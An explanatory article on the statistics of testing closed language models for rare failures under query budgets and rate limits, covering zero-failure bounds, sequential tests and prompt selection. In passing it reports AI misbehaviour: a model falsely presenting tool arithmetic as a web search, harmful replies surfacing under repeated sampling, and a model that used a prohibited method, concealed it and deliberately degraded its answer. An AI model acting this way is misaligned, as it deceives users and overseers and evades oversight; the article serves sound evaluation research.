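# Testing closed AI models for rare failures under query budgets and rate limits

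## Why rare failures matter and who tests for them

Testing a language model for rare failures means looking for harmful or otherwise unwanted behaviour that appears only once in thousands or millions of replies, or trying to show that it is rarer than a stated rate. The failure might be usable instructions for making a poison gas, or a false statement that the model has looked something up. Companies that build models run these tests before release. Outside testers also run them, usually with a small budget and access only to the replies.

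How an outsider can test a model depends first on whether it is open-weight or closed. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so anyone with the hardware can alter the model and run it as often as they like. A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stays on the developer's servers. Outsiders reach it through an app or, for larger tests, through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send prompts and receive replies. The developer charges for the API by use.

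### How the same prompt gets different answers

A language model builds its reply from tokens, units of text that are usually parts of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. If the software always picks the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding, the reply to a given prompt hardly changes between tries. Chat services normally pick at random according to these probabilities instead, so a token with a 2% probability comes up about once in fifty draws.

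One token sampled early can determine the rest of the reply. Suppose a model almost always responds to a request for help with a scam with an opening such as "I can't", but once in a thousand tries it starts with "Sure". Because every later token depends on the text so far, a reply that begins with "Sure" is far more likely to go on to give the help. Someone who sent the prompt once would almost certainly see a refusal and might well mark the prompt as safe.

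*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that mark would be wrong. The study used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public set of test prompts, without jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's safety training. One request asked how to write a deceptive email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. Five open-weight models, all with safety training, answered each request once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times with random draws. A language model trained for the job scored every reply as the grader, the term for any model, program or person that decides whether a reply counts as a failure.

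Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave a single greedy reply to each. After 10,000 tries per request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B tied with Llama on single replies but was ten percentage points lower after 10,000 tries.

Some of the increase may come from the grader. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, that alone would cause nearly two thirds of the requests to be counted as harmful. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the grader errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's replies. The five models are also small by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to large closed models, though the general pattern does seem to hold there. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong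 and colleagues (2025) worked largely with Anthropic's Claude models and found many prompts that sometimes produced the unwanted behaviour, but less than 1% of the time. These included jailbreaks that appeared to have failed. They call the probability that a fixed prompt produces the behaviour on any one try its elicitation probability.

Here, a sample is one reply to one prompt. For an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, a sample is one complete run. The failure rate is the probability that a sample shows the unwanted behaviour, and it applies only to a stated version of the model and a stated population of prompts.

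A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 can mean that every prompt in the population fails once in a thousand tries, or that one prompt in a thousand fails every time and the rest never do. A tester who sends a single prompt 10,000 times will almost surely catch the failure in the first case and miss it in the second. Sending 10,000 different prompts once each is equally likely to catch the failure in both cases, but the results won't show which case it is.

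### What a small rate means at a billion messages a day

Such failures survive partly because of how models are trained. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that developers train a model to keep its average error low, and that a model can do well on average while producing something highly undesirable on a small set of unusual inputs. The paper is concerned with failure rates from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, which would matter little if a model answered only a few thousand questions a year.

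A billion messages a day is a cautious estimate for one large service, ChatGPT. OpenAI (2025) reported that people were sending it over 2.5 billion messages a day when OpenAI's tools had somewhat more than half a billion users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts weekly users at 1.2 billion, so the daily count is probably a good deal higher now.

At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a billion messages a day contain about 10,000 failures. Evaluation sets, according to Jones and colleagues, typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts. If a tester draws 1,000 prompts from the same traffic and sends each once, the expected number of failures is one hundredth, and 99 times out of 100 the test shows none at all. The same calculation for other rates gives:

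| Failure rate | Failures per day in a billion messages | Chance that 1,000 samples show none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 100 | 99.99% |

Even in the top row, a model that fails a million times a day would show no failures in a 1,000-sample test more than a third of the time.

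The table assumes that the test prompts perfectly represent real use. They rarely do, and this mismatch can also make a test miss failures. Jones and colleagues separate this problem from that of test size, pointing out that even a perfectly representative test misses failures if it is small enough relative to the deployment.

Failure rates measured in real use fall in the range where this matters. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues counted misbehaviour in a filtered portion of ChatGPT traffic. One kind was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool to do sums and presents this to the user as a web search. They found it in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, or roughly 1 in 2,800. A test of 1,000 samples from that traffic would have had about a 70% chance of missing it entirely.

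The middle column of the table does not measure harm. Calculator hacking is a small deception, and thousands of trivial failures a day may matter less than one set of working instructions for a chemical weapon.

It is also easy to overlook that a failure rate measured on one kind of request applies only to requests of that kind. Suppose a team measures a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 on requests for weapons instructions, and 1 in 10,000 messages is such a request. A billion messages a day then include 100,000 of these requests and produce about one failure. Multiplying the rate by all billion messages would wrongly give 10,000. However, people who want the harmful answer can ask again, which raises the risk. If a prompt works once in a thousand tries, a user who scripts a thousand attempts has a better than even chance of getting the answer at least once.

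### Who runs the tests

Developers can see more than other testers because they can run an unreleased model on their own machines and have records of how people use earlier ones. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million past conversations. Even so, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

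Developers publish some of their results in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. OpenAI's cards include results on prompts from real use that had already made a model misbehave. A model's score on such prompts shows how it handles difficult cases, but doesn't directly show how often it fails in ordinary use.

A second group is evaluators to whom developers grant special access, often before release. They include METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that specialise in testing advanced models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. This access can be limited. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, testers often share one API connection with a usage cap, and some now get days with a model instead of weeks. Developers also grant access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore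 have to stay on good terms with the companies.

Independent researchers, whether at universities, at small nonprofits or on their own, mostly have the same paid accounts as other customers. They can start without an invitation, which makes their work a useful check on a system card, but three things limit how much testing they can do. The developer charges for the tokens in every prompt and reply. Rate limits cap the requests or tokens an account may use in a given time, so a large test can take days even for a well-funded researcher. The developer may also suspend an account whose traffic looks like misuse, as traffic from a test for harmful replies tends to.

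The forum post *Model access for third-parties* ranks cost and rate limits fourth among five causes of a widening gap between insiders and outsiders, behind the possibility that developers stop releasing their best models, the delay before release, and the safeguards on public versions. But the post is mainly about outsiders who want to use the models for their own research. Cost and rate limits matter much more to someone measuring a rare failure in a model already on sale, because this takes many queries. Angell and colleagues could generate over 3 million replies from each of their five models because the models were open-weight. On a closed model, each reply would have required a billed request, and the requests were harmful.

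### Showing that a failure exists and showing that it is rare

These limits affect some claims far more than others. To show that a model can produce a given failure, a researcher needs one example: the prompt, the reply, the model version, and a judgement, which others can check, that the reply is a failure. It does not matter how the researcher found the prompt. Red-teamers, who deliberately search for inputs that make a model misbehave, can therefore try anything and discard the attempts that did not work. Skill and luck can make up for a small query budget in this kind of search.

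The same example gives almost no evidence of how often the failure occurs. A prompt that someone found after a month of clever searching might resemble one in every thousand messages, or it might resemble nothing an ordinary user will ever type.

Showing that a failure is rarer than some rate takes many samples, drawn from the population of prompts that the claim covers. A tester who picks prompts by hand can report only what happened on those prompts. No number of clean replies can show that the rate is zero, only that it is probably below a ceiling, which is about three divided by the number of samples when a test finds no failures. A thousand clean replies are therefore consistent with a failure rate of 3 in 1,000, which would produce three million failures a day at a billion messages a day. Angell and colleagues warn that evaluations with few samples may give a false sense of security.

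Disputing a developer's stated failure rate also takes many queries. One verified example disproves a claim that a model never does a certain thing. But if the developer states that the model does it once in 10,000 replies, an outsider who finds one failure in 1,000 samples has not contradicted the claim, because a test of that size would turn up at least one failure about one time in ten even if the stated rate were correct.

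## How many samples a claim about a failure rate needs

The ceiling of about three divided by the number of samples comes from a short calculation. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each sample. It then gives a clean sample with probability 1 − p, and n clean samples in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, provided that the samples are independent. A tester who has just seen n clean samples can ask how large p could be before such a run became hard to believe. The usual convention puts the limit at a 5% chance:

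(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −2.996, and for small p the denominator is almost exactly −p, so n is close to 3/p. Conversely, n samples with no failures rule out failure rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is the zero-failure bound. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05, and the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean samples needed, 95% confidence | Clean samples needed, 99% confidence |
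|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

A claim about a rate ten times lower needs ten times as many samples. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more samples.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the ceiling, a test of this size would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no failures. It is not the probability that this model's rate is below the ceiling, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

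The rule became widely known through medicine. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, a 1983 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* about "zero numerators", such as the 0 in 0 complications in 40 operations. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to apply 3/n, for n above 30, to published complication rates of zero and to disasters they had not yet had. A surgeon with 40 operations and no complications can rule out only complication rates above about 7%.

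### When the test finds a failure or two

A test that finds one failure still gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but a higher one than if it had found none. The bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing one failure or none is only 5%. For small p, the equation is e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05, where m = n × p is the expected number of failures, and the solution is m = 4.74. For two failures, the bracket becomes 1 + m + m²/2 and the solution is m = 6.30.

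| Failures seen in n samples | 95% ceiling | Samples needed for a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 300,000 | 0 to 3.69/n |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 474,000 | 0.025/n to 5.57/n |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 630,000 | 0.24/n to 7.22/n |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 775,000 | 0.62/n to 8.77/n |

The last column holds the Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934. Its upper end is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the rate at which k or more would. Statistical software calculates both ends from the beta distribution. The lower end is the 2.5% point of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, and the upper end is the 97.5% point of one with parameters k + 1 and n − k. With no failures, the lower end is zero.

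Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself. The textbook approximation, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for rare failures. With no observed failures, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the failure rate were known to be exactly zero.

After a test with no failures, software that computes a two-sided 95% interval gives an upper bound of 3.7/n, not 3/n, because half of the 5% is assigned to the lower end. A tester who only wants an upper bound can use 3/n, but should state that it is one-sided.

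These intervals are wide. One failure in 10,000 samples suggests a rate of 1 in 10,000, but the interval runs from about 1 in 395,000 to 1 in 1,800. Narrowing it requires observing more failures. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report on self-driving cars for the research organisation RAND, gives the number of failures needed for a relative precision of δ as (1.96/δ)². Estimating a rate to within 20% therefore takes about 96 failures, or about 9.6 million samples for a language model that fails once in 100,000.

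### How often a good model fails the test

The calculations so far limit the chance of passing a bad model, which reliability engineers call consumer's risk. A test can also fail a good model, and the chance of that is called producer's risk. Butler and Finelli use both terms in their account of life testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

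A test of 3/p samples that allows no failures fixes the consumer's risk at 5% but does not control the producer's risk. Suppose the limit p is 1 in 100,000 and the model's true failure rate is half that, 1 in 200,000. In 300,000 samples, the model will average 1.5 failures, and the chance of none is e^(−1.5), or 22%. The other 78% of the time, the tester cannot claim that the rate is below the limit, even though it is. A model whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit passes 74% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, a model needs a failure rate about 13 times lower than the limit.

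The remedy is to allow some failures and take more samples, with both numbers fixed before the test begins. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, with the chance of passing a model exactly at the limit held at 5%, the options look like this:

| Failures allowed | Samples | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% | 92% |
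| 2 | 630,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | 1,944,000 | 82% | over 99.9% |

Allowing one failure is worth the extra samples if the tester expects the model to fail far less often than the limit allows. If the model's failure rate is only half the limit, a fair test takes nearly two million samples. A small budget therefore puts models that are good but not outstanding at a disadvantage. A tester who reports that a model "did not meet" a limit of 1 in 100,000 should also give the chance that a satisfactory model would have got the same result.

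### Contradicting a developer's figure

Suppose a developer states that its model fails no more than once in 100,000 samples. An outsider sends 5,000 prompts from the same population and finds one failure. If the model failed exactly once per 100,000 samples, the chance of finding at least one failure in a test of that size would be only 4.9%, so the result contradicts the claim at the conventional 5% level. Two failures in 30,000 samples also contradict it, since the chance of finding at least two at that rate is 3.7%. Supporting the claim at the same level takes about 300,000 samples without a failure, sixty times as many as in the first test.

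This difference arises because almost all samples will be clean whether the model's failure rate is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000. A single clean sample therefore shifts the odds between those two rates by less than 0.01%, while a single failure shifts them by a factor of ten.

The small test has a good chance of contradicting a false claim only if the claim is badly wrong. Suppose a developer states a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, 5,000 samples will contradict the claim 39% of the time, and 30,000 samples will do so 80% of the time. If the true rate is 1 in 50,000, even 30,000 samples will contradict it only 12% of the time. An outsider who runs 30,000 samples without contradicting the claim has therefore learned little more than that the true rate is probably not ten times the stated one.

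Selective publication can make a correct claim look false. If twenty groups each ran 5,000 samples to test the same correct claim, there would be a 63% chance that at least one group found a failure. If only that group published, readers would see a contradiction at the 5% level. To judge that result, they would need to know about all twenty tests, totaling 100,000 samples.

Anthropic published a figure of this size in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected customers. Anthropic reports that earlier versions of the model, in a few instances, took actions they appeared to recognise as disallowed and then tried to conceal them. In one case the model obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, then reasoned that its submission should not be too accurate. Anthropic puts the frequency during internal testing at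 "<0.001% of interactions", or fewer than 1 in 100,000.

The card also reports a figure from automated monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts, and none of these came from the final version. Anthropic warns that the rate may be higher in settings where the possibility of a cover-up is more noticeable.

Outsiders could not check the 1 in 100,000 figure. It describes earlier versions of the model, which Anthropic tested internally and shared with some outside pilot users. The final version had no general release either. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company deployed it internally first and then gave it to a small set of customers. The figure also covers only internal interactions, and nobody outside could draw prompts from that population. A pilot user who caught one concealment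 in 5,000 tasks would have had a striking example, but it would not have contradicted the figure, because those tasks came from a different population.

Neither figure comes with a count of interactions, so readers can't calculate an interval. Anthropic describes three cases of concealment. If those were the only ones, a share below 1 in 100,000 implies more than 300,000 interactions, and a 95% ceiling of 1 in 100,000 would need about 775,000. The published figure seems to be the share of interactions in which Anthropic noticed the behaviour, not a ceiling on the true rate. The difference could matter for concealment in particular, because successful cover-ups would not be counted.

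### What prior knowledge adds

A confidence bound uses only the test results. A Bayesian analysis also uses a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the tester believed about the failure rate before testing. Updating the prior with the test results gives a posterior distribution. The tester can then say that, given the prior and the results, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below some value. People tend to misread confidence bounds as statements of this kind.

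For independent samples, the most convenient prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b. After k failures in n samples, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + n − k. The prior thus works like extra data, adding about a to the count of failures and b to the count of clean samples.

Someone who knows nothing in advance might set both parameters to 1, which makes every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. A clean test then gives a 95% bound of almost exactly 3/n. Setting both to one half, another standard way to express ignorance, gives 1.92/n. Setting both to zero is also standard, but gives no usable posterior after a clean test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that, because of such conflicts, testers who find no failures should replace supposedly neutral priors with one that represents what they know.

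A strong prior can greatly reduce the number of samples a tester needs. Suppose a tester has 30,000 clean samples and wants to claim with 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. A prior with a = 1 and b = 270,000 is enough, because the posterior is then nearly the same as it would be after 300,000 clean samples. But nine tenths of the evidence comes from the prior, so anyone who doubts the prior has no reason to accept the conclusion.

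Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the same problem for safety-critical programs. An observer who starts from their version of complete ignorance and sees a program run for some time without failing should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing. They add that someone who wants to believe a program will typically run for a million hours before failing, but tests it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe this from the start.

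The most natural source for a strong prior is the record of earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini consider a simplified case where each product of a development method either meets its target or doesn't. An observer with no prior opinion who has seen n successes in n attempts should put the probability of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good releases in a row, that probability is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that the next release misses its target. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure such similarity for software. This difficulty arose with Mythos Preview, whose gain in capability over the last model was unusually large. In its risk report, Anthropic therefore gave less weight than before to the good record of previous models.

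Saving samples is one reason to use priors. Another is that 95% upper bounds, which seem cautious, can backfire when people use them in further calculations, as *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly notes that when analysts combine several bounds from the rule of three, the pessimism compounds.

Suppose a tester checks a model for twenty kinds of failure, using 1,000 samples for each, and finds none. The 95% ceiling for each rate is about 3 in 1,000, and the ceiling for their sum is also about 3 in 1,000, not the 6% obtained by adding the twenty ceilings. If the rates really added up to 6%, the chance of twenty clean tests would be e^(−60), effectively zero. A tester who calculates a full posterior distribution for each rate can avoid most of this exaggeration by combining the distributions instead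 of adding their upper ends.

### Looking at results along the way

All the confidence levels above assume that the tester fixes the number of samples in advance and judges the results once. In practice, people watch the results come in. A tester checking a stated rate of 1 in 100,000 might plan to declare a contradiction after one failure in the first 5,000 samples, and otherwise continue to 30,000 samples and look for two failures. Each rule alone wrongly contradicts a correct claim less than 5% of the time, but together they do so 7.4% of the time. A tester who kept sampling and applied the 5% rule after every reply would eventually contradict any correct claim.

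Restarting causes the same problem in the other direction. A model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a zero-failure test. If the tester discards each run that contains a failure and starts again, up to three runs in all, the chance rises to 14%.

A test can allow early stopping if its rules account for it from the start. The classic method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The tester picks two failure rates, for example an unacceptable 1 in 100,000 and a satisfactory 1 in a million. After each sample, the tester divides the probability of all the results so far under the unacceptable rate by their probability under the satisfactory rate. This ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by ten, and each clean sample lowers it by 0.0009%. The tester rejects the model if the ratio reaches 19 and accepts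 it if the ratio falls to 1/19, which keeps both kinds of error near 5%.

With these settings, a model that never fails passes after about 327,000 samples. One failure raises that to about 583,000. A second failure within about the first 184,000 samples ends the test with a rejection. A model that fails once in 10,000 samples will usually produce two failures within the first few tens of thousands, so the tester finds the problem with far fewer samples than a pass requires.

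Stopping early does not similarly reduce the number of samples needed when no failures appear. If a stopping rule let a tester declare the rate below 1 in 100,000 after 100,000 samples without a failure, a model with a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would pass 37% of the time. Keeping that chance at 5% requires about 300,000 samples without a failure, however often the tester checks the results.

A tester who only wants to contradict a stated rate can use a simpler version, which has no planned end and allows any number of checks along the way. The tester chooses an alternative rate beforehand, say 1 in 10,000 against a stated 1 in 100,000, and tracks the ratio of the results' probability under the alternative to their probability under the stated rate. If the stated rate is correct, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the tester can reject the stated rate when it does.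 Two failures are enough if the second arrives within about 17,900 samples. In a test of fixed size, two failures in up to 35,500 samples would be enough, about twice the limit that applies when the tester can check at any time.

The test's power depends on the alternative chosen. With an alternative of 1 in 1,000, one failure in the first 1,600 samples is enough to reject the claim. But the ratio falls quickly while no failures appear, and the test soon loses its power to detect smaller discrepancies. This version still seems the most practical for an outsider who pays for every reply and may lose the account midway, because an interrupted test remains valid.

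### When engineers could not test enough

Researchers in other fields faced this problem long before it arose for language models. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, considered software for systems such as aircraft controls, with a required failure probability of about one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so seeing a single failure would take about 1,141,550 years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

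They also examined two ways around the problem. One was to track how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, and to extrapolate the trend. When they applied this method to data from a real debugging experiment, it predicted that one program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

The other was redundancy. If three separately written programs vote on every output, and each fails once in a million runs, the vote fails only about three times in a trillion if the programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would. A language model with a separate safety filter may have the same problem. If each misses one harmful request in 1,000, the combination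 misses one in a million only if the requests that get past the model are no more likely than others to get past the filter.

Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove a model of joint failure but can never prove it at these extreme reliabilities. A feasible test that finds failures can disprove independence, but one that finds none cannot establish it, because the joint failures that matter may be too rare to appear.

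Regulators and engineers used the software anyway and relied on other assurance. In civil aviation, the certification guidance specified which practices developers should follow and what they should document, but set no numerical target for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini thought this gave far too little assurance, because a very low failure probability was still required and nobody had shown that good practice achieved it. The approach lasted, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes guidance that still does not endorse methods for predicting software reliability, on the grounds that their results do not deserve confidence.

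Littlewood and Strigini report that the British nuclear industry's guidelines never let a plant assume that its safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower overall risk had to get it from separate safety systems. This seems the more honest solution, because the assumed failure rate remains practical to test. A zero-failure test at that level takes about 30,000 demands.

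Makers of self-driving cars took a third route, putting the system on the road and measuring it there. Kalra and Paddock had calculated how much driving it would take to test the cars before release. American drivers were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so showing at 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet was no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the fleet was 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. They recommended simulation, tests of particular scenarios, pilot studies, and regulation designed to change as evidence came in.

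By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance given by the simplest of those calculations. But it drove those miles in service, not in a test that had to be finished before release. Waymo describes the mileage data as retrospective validation and judges readiness by a safety case, a structured argument that draws on several kinds of evidence.

Measuring more common events also helped. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Over that distance, those rates give about 64 crashes for Waymo and 203 for human drivers, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Deaths are so much rarer that the same distance would show very little about how the death rates compare. The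 result also applies to the conditions in which the cars drove, and Quartz (2026) notes that they use only urban roads mapped in advance.

In one respect, language models are easier to test than aircraft or cars. Their failure rate is per reply rather than per hour, and computers can generate many replies at once, so a test of 300,000 samples is large but not unreasonable. Butler and Finelli found that even extreme reliability could be measurable in a system that rarely receives an input in use, if testers can run the inputs much faster. With one input a month in use and a tenth of a second per test, their million years of testing fell to 16 days.

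Looking back after nearly two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster and cheaper computers had made very large simulated tests feasible for conventional software too. Their doubts were now about whether the simulated conditions were right and whether the program that judged each output could be trusted.

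## Choosing prompts and grading the outputs

Both of Littlewood and Strigini's doubts apply to language models, where the prompts set the test conditions and a grader judges the outputs.

A model's failure rate can differ greatly between prompt distributions, the populations from which tests draw their prompts. Williams and colleagues report rates for GPT-5.4 on ordinary ChatGPT traffic and on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real prompts that had already made a model misbehave. The model produced disallowed hateful content in 5.7% of its replies to the difficult prompts, about 150 times the rate in ordinary traffic (39 per 100,000 replies). For sexual content, the gap was about 60-fold. For extremism, the difficult prompts produced no failures while ordinary traffic contained nearly 5 per 100,000, so no fixed factor converts one kind of rate into the other.

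### Where outsiders can get prompts

Public chat logs are the closest an outsider can get to ordinary use. One log, WildChat, contains conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its makers gave people free access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in return for permission to publish the transcripts. A tester cuts off each conversation after one of the user's messages and has the model under test write the next reply. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates measured this way are a rough but useful guide to those in ChatGPT.

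The log has gaps. People who know that strangers will read their chats probably leave out private matters, and conversations from 2023 contain little of the work that people now give to agents. The log also contains too few rare requests to rule out low failure rates on them. If 1 conversation in 10,000 asks about weapons, then 300,000 prompts include about 30 such requests. Even if all 30 replies are clean, the model could still fail on up to about 10% of requests of that kind.

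To test a rare kind of request, a tester can have another model write the prompts. Jones and colleagues did this for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned to be helpful without the usual refusals, instructed it to generate queries designed to elicit, for example, how chlorine gas is made, and sampled 100,000 prompts from it. An outsider could do much the same with an open-weight model. Anyone with the same model and instruction can sample from the same distribution, which makes the result easy to check. But the prompts reflect one model's typical phrasing, and Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

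Deliberately difficult prompts find failures with far fewer samples, but they can be a poor guide even to whether a failure is becoming more common. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of Challenging Prompts that led to help with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate of the same failure in real traffic fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the rate in traffic had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the difficult prompts indicated the right direction in seven.

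A tester who cares about both ordinary use and dangerous requests can run two tests and report two rates. To combine the rates, the tester would need to know each kind of prompt's share of real use, which outsiders mostly don't. In either case, the tester should say where the prompts came from. Another researcher can't test a claim of "below 1 in 100,000" unless it specifies the prompts, as in "below 1 in 100,000 on user messages drawn at random from WildChat."

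### More prompts or more repeats

A budget of 300,000 samples could cover 300,000 prompts sent once each, or 300 prompts sent 1,000 times each. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 always triggers the failure and the rest never do. The 300,000 different prompts would produce about 30 failures, but the 300 prompts would have only a 3% chance of including at least one that triggers it. The other 97% of the time, the test would find no failures, and a tester who treated the results as 300,000 independent samples would report an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the failure rate, when the true rate is 1 in 10,000.

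Survey researchers have a standard measure of this loss, because ten people from one household tell them less about a city than ten people from ten households. It is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)r

Here k is the number of repeats per prompt and r is the correlation between repeats of the same prompt. Dividing the number of samples by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of equally informative independent samples. For rare failures, r is nearly the chance that a prompt that has just produced a failure will produce another on the next try. In the example, that chance is 1, so the design effect is 1,000 and the 300,000 samples are only as informative as 300 independent ones. If every prompt had the same small elicitation probability, r would be zero and repeats would be as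 informative as new prompts.

| How 300,000 samples are split | Effective size, r = 0.01 | Effective size, r = 0.1 | Effective size, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 prompts, once each | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 30,000 prompts, 10 times each | 275,000 | 158,000 | 30,000 |
| 3,000 prompts, 100 times each | 151,000 | 27,500 | 3,000 |
| 300 prompts, 1,000 times each | 27,300 | 2,970 | 300 |

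If r is right, putting the effective size into the 3/n rule gives a ceiling that is, if anything, a little too high. But a clean test contains no failures from which to estimate r. Without evidence from elsewhere, it is safest to assume that r is 1 and count only distinct prompts. A clean test of 300 distinct prompts then gives a ceiling of 1 in 100, however often the tester repeated them.

Near-duplicates cause the same loss as repeats. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this loss on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each of its school maths templates into many variants. The correlation between variants of one template was about 0.74. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95%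 intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Coding tasks from the same software project were much less correlated, at about 0.04.

Qiu also checked whether a small pilot could predict the loss. For the ten-by-ten design, the plain formula predicted only a 2.77-fold increase in the standard deviation. After Qiu allowed for the small pool of templates, the prediction was 3.49-fold, close to the measured 3.52-fold. These correlations are for success on maths and coding tasks, and those for rare failures could be quite different. Still, they are a reason to be cautious about synthetic prompts. If 300,000 prompts came from 50 templates and the correlation were 0.74, they would provide about as much information as 68 independent prompts.

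When new prompts are freely available, as they nearly are when drawn from a chat log, it is best to sample one reply per prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows that, for a fixed total number of replies, the variance due to differences between prompts grows in proportion to the number of replies per prompt. The paper derives this for a different quantity, but the same reasoning applies here.

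Other prompts are expensive. A realistic scenario for an agent may take someone a day to build. If a new prompt costs C and one more reply costs c, the most precise estimate for a given spend comes from

k = √((C/c) × (1 − r)/r)

repeats of each prompt. If a scenario costs 100 times as much as a run and r is 0.1, that means 30 runs per scenario. If the scenario costs only ten times as much, it means nine or ten.

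Testers sometimes run out of new prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined how to allocate a fixed number of API calls on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to use all 200 questions before trying other wordings.

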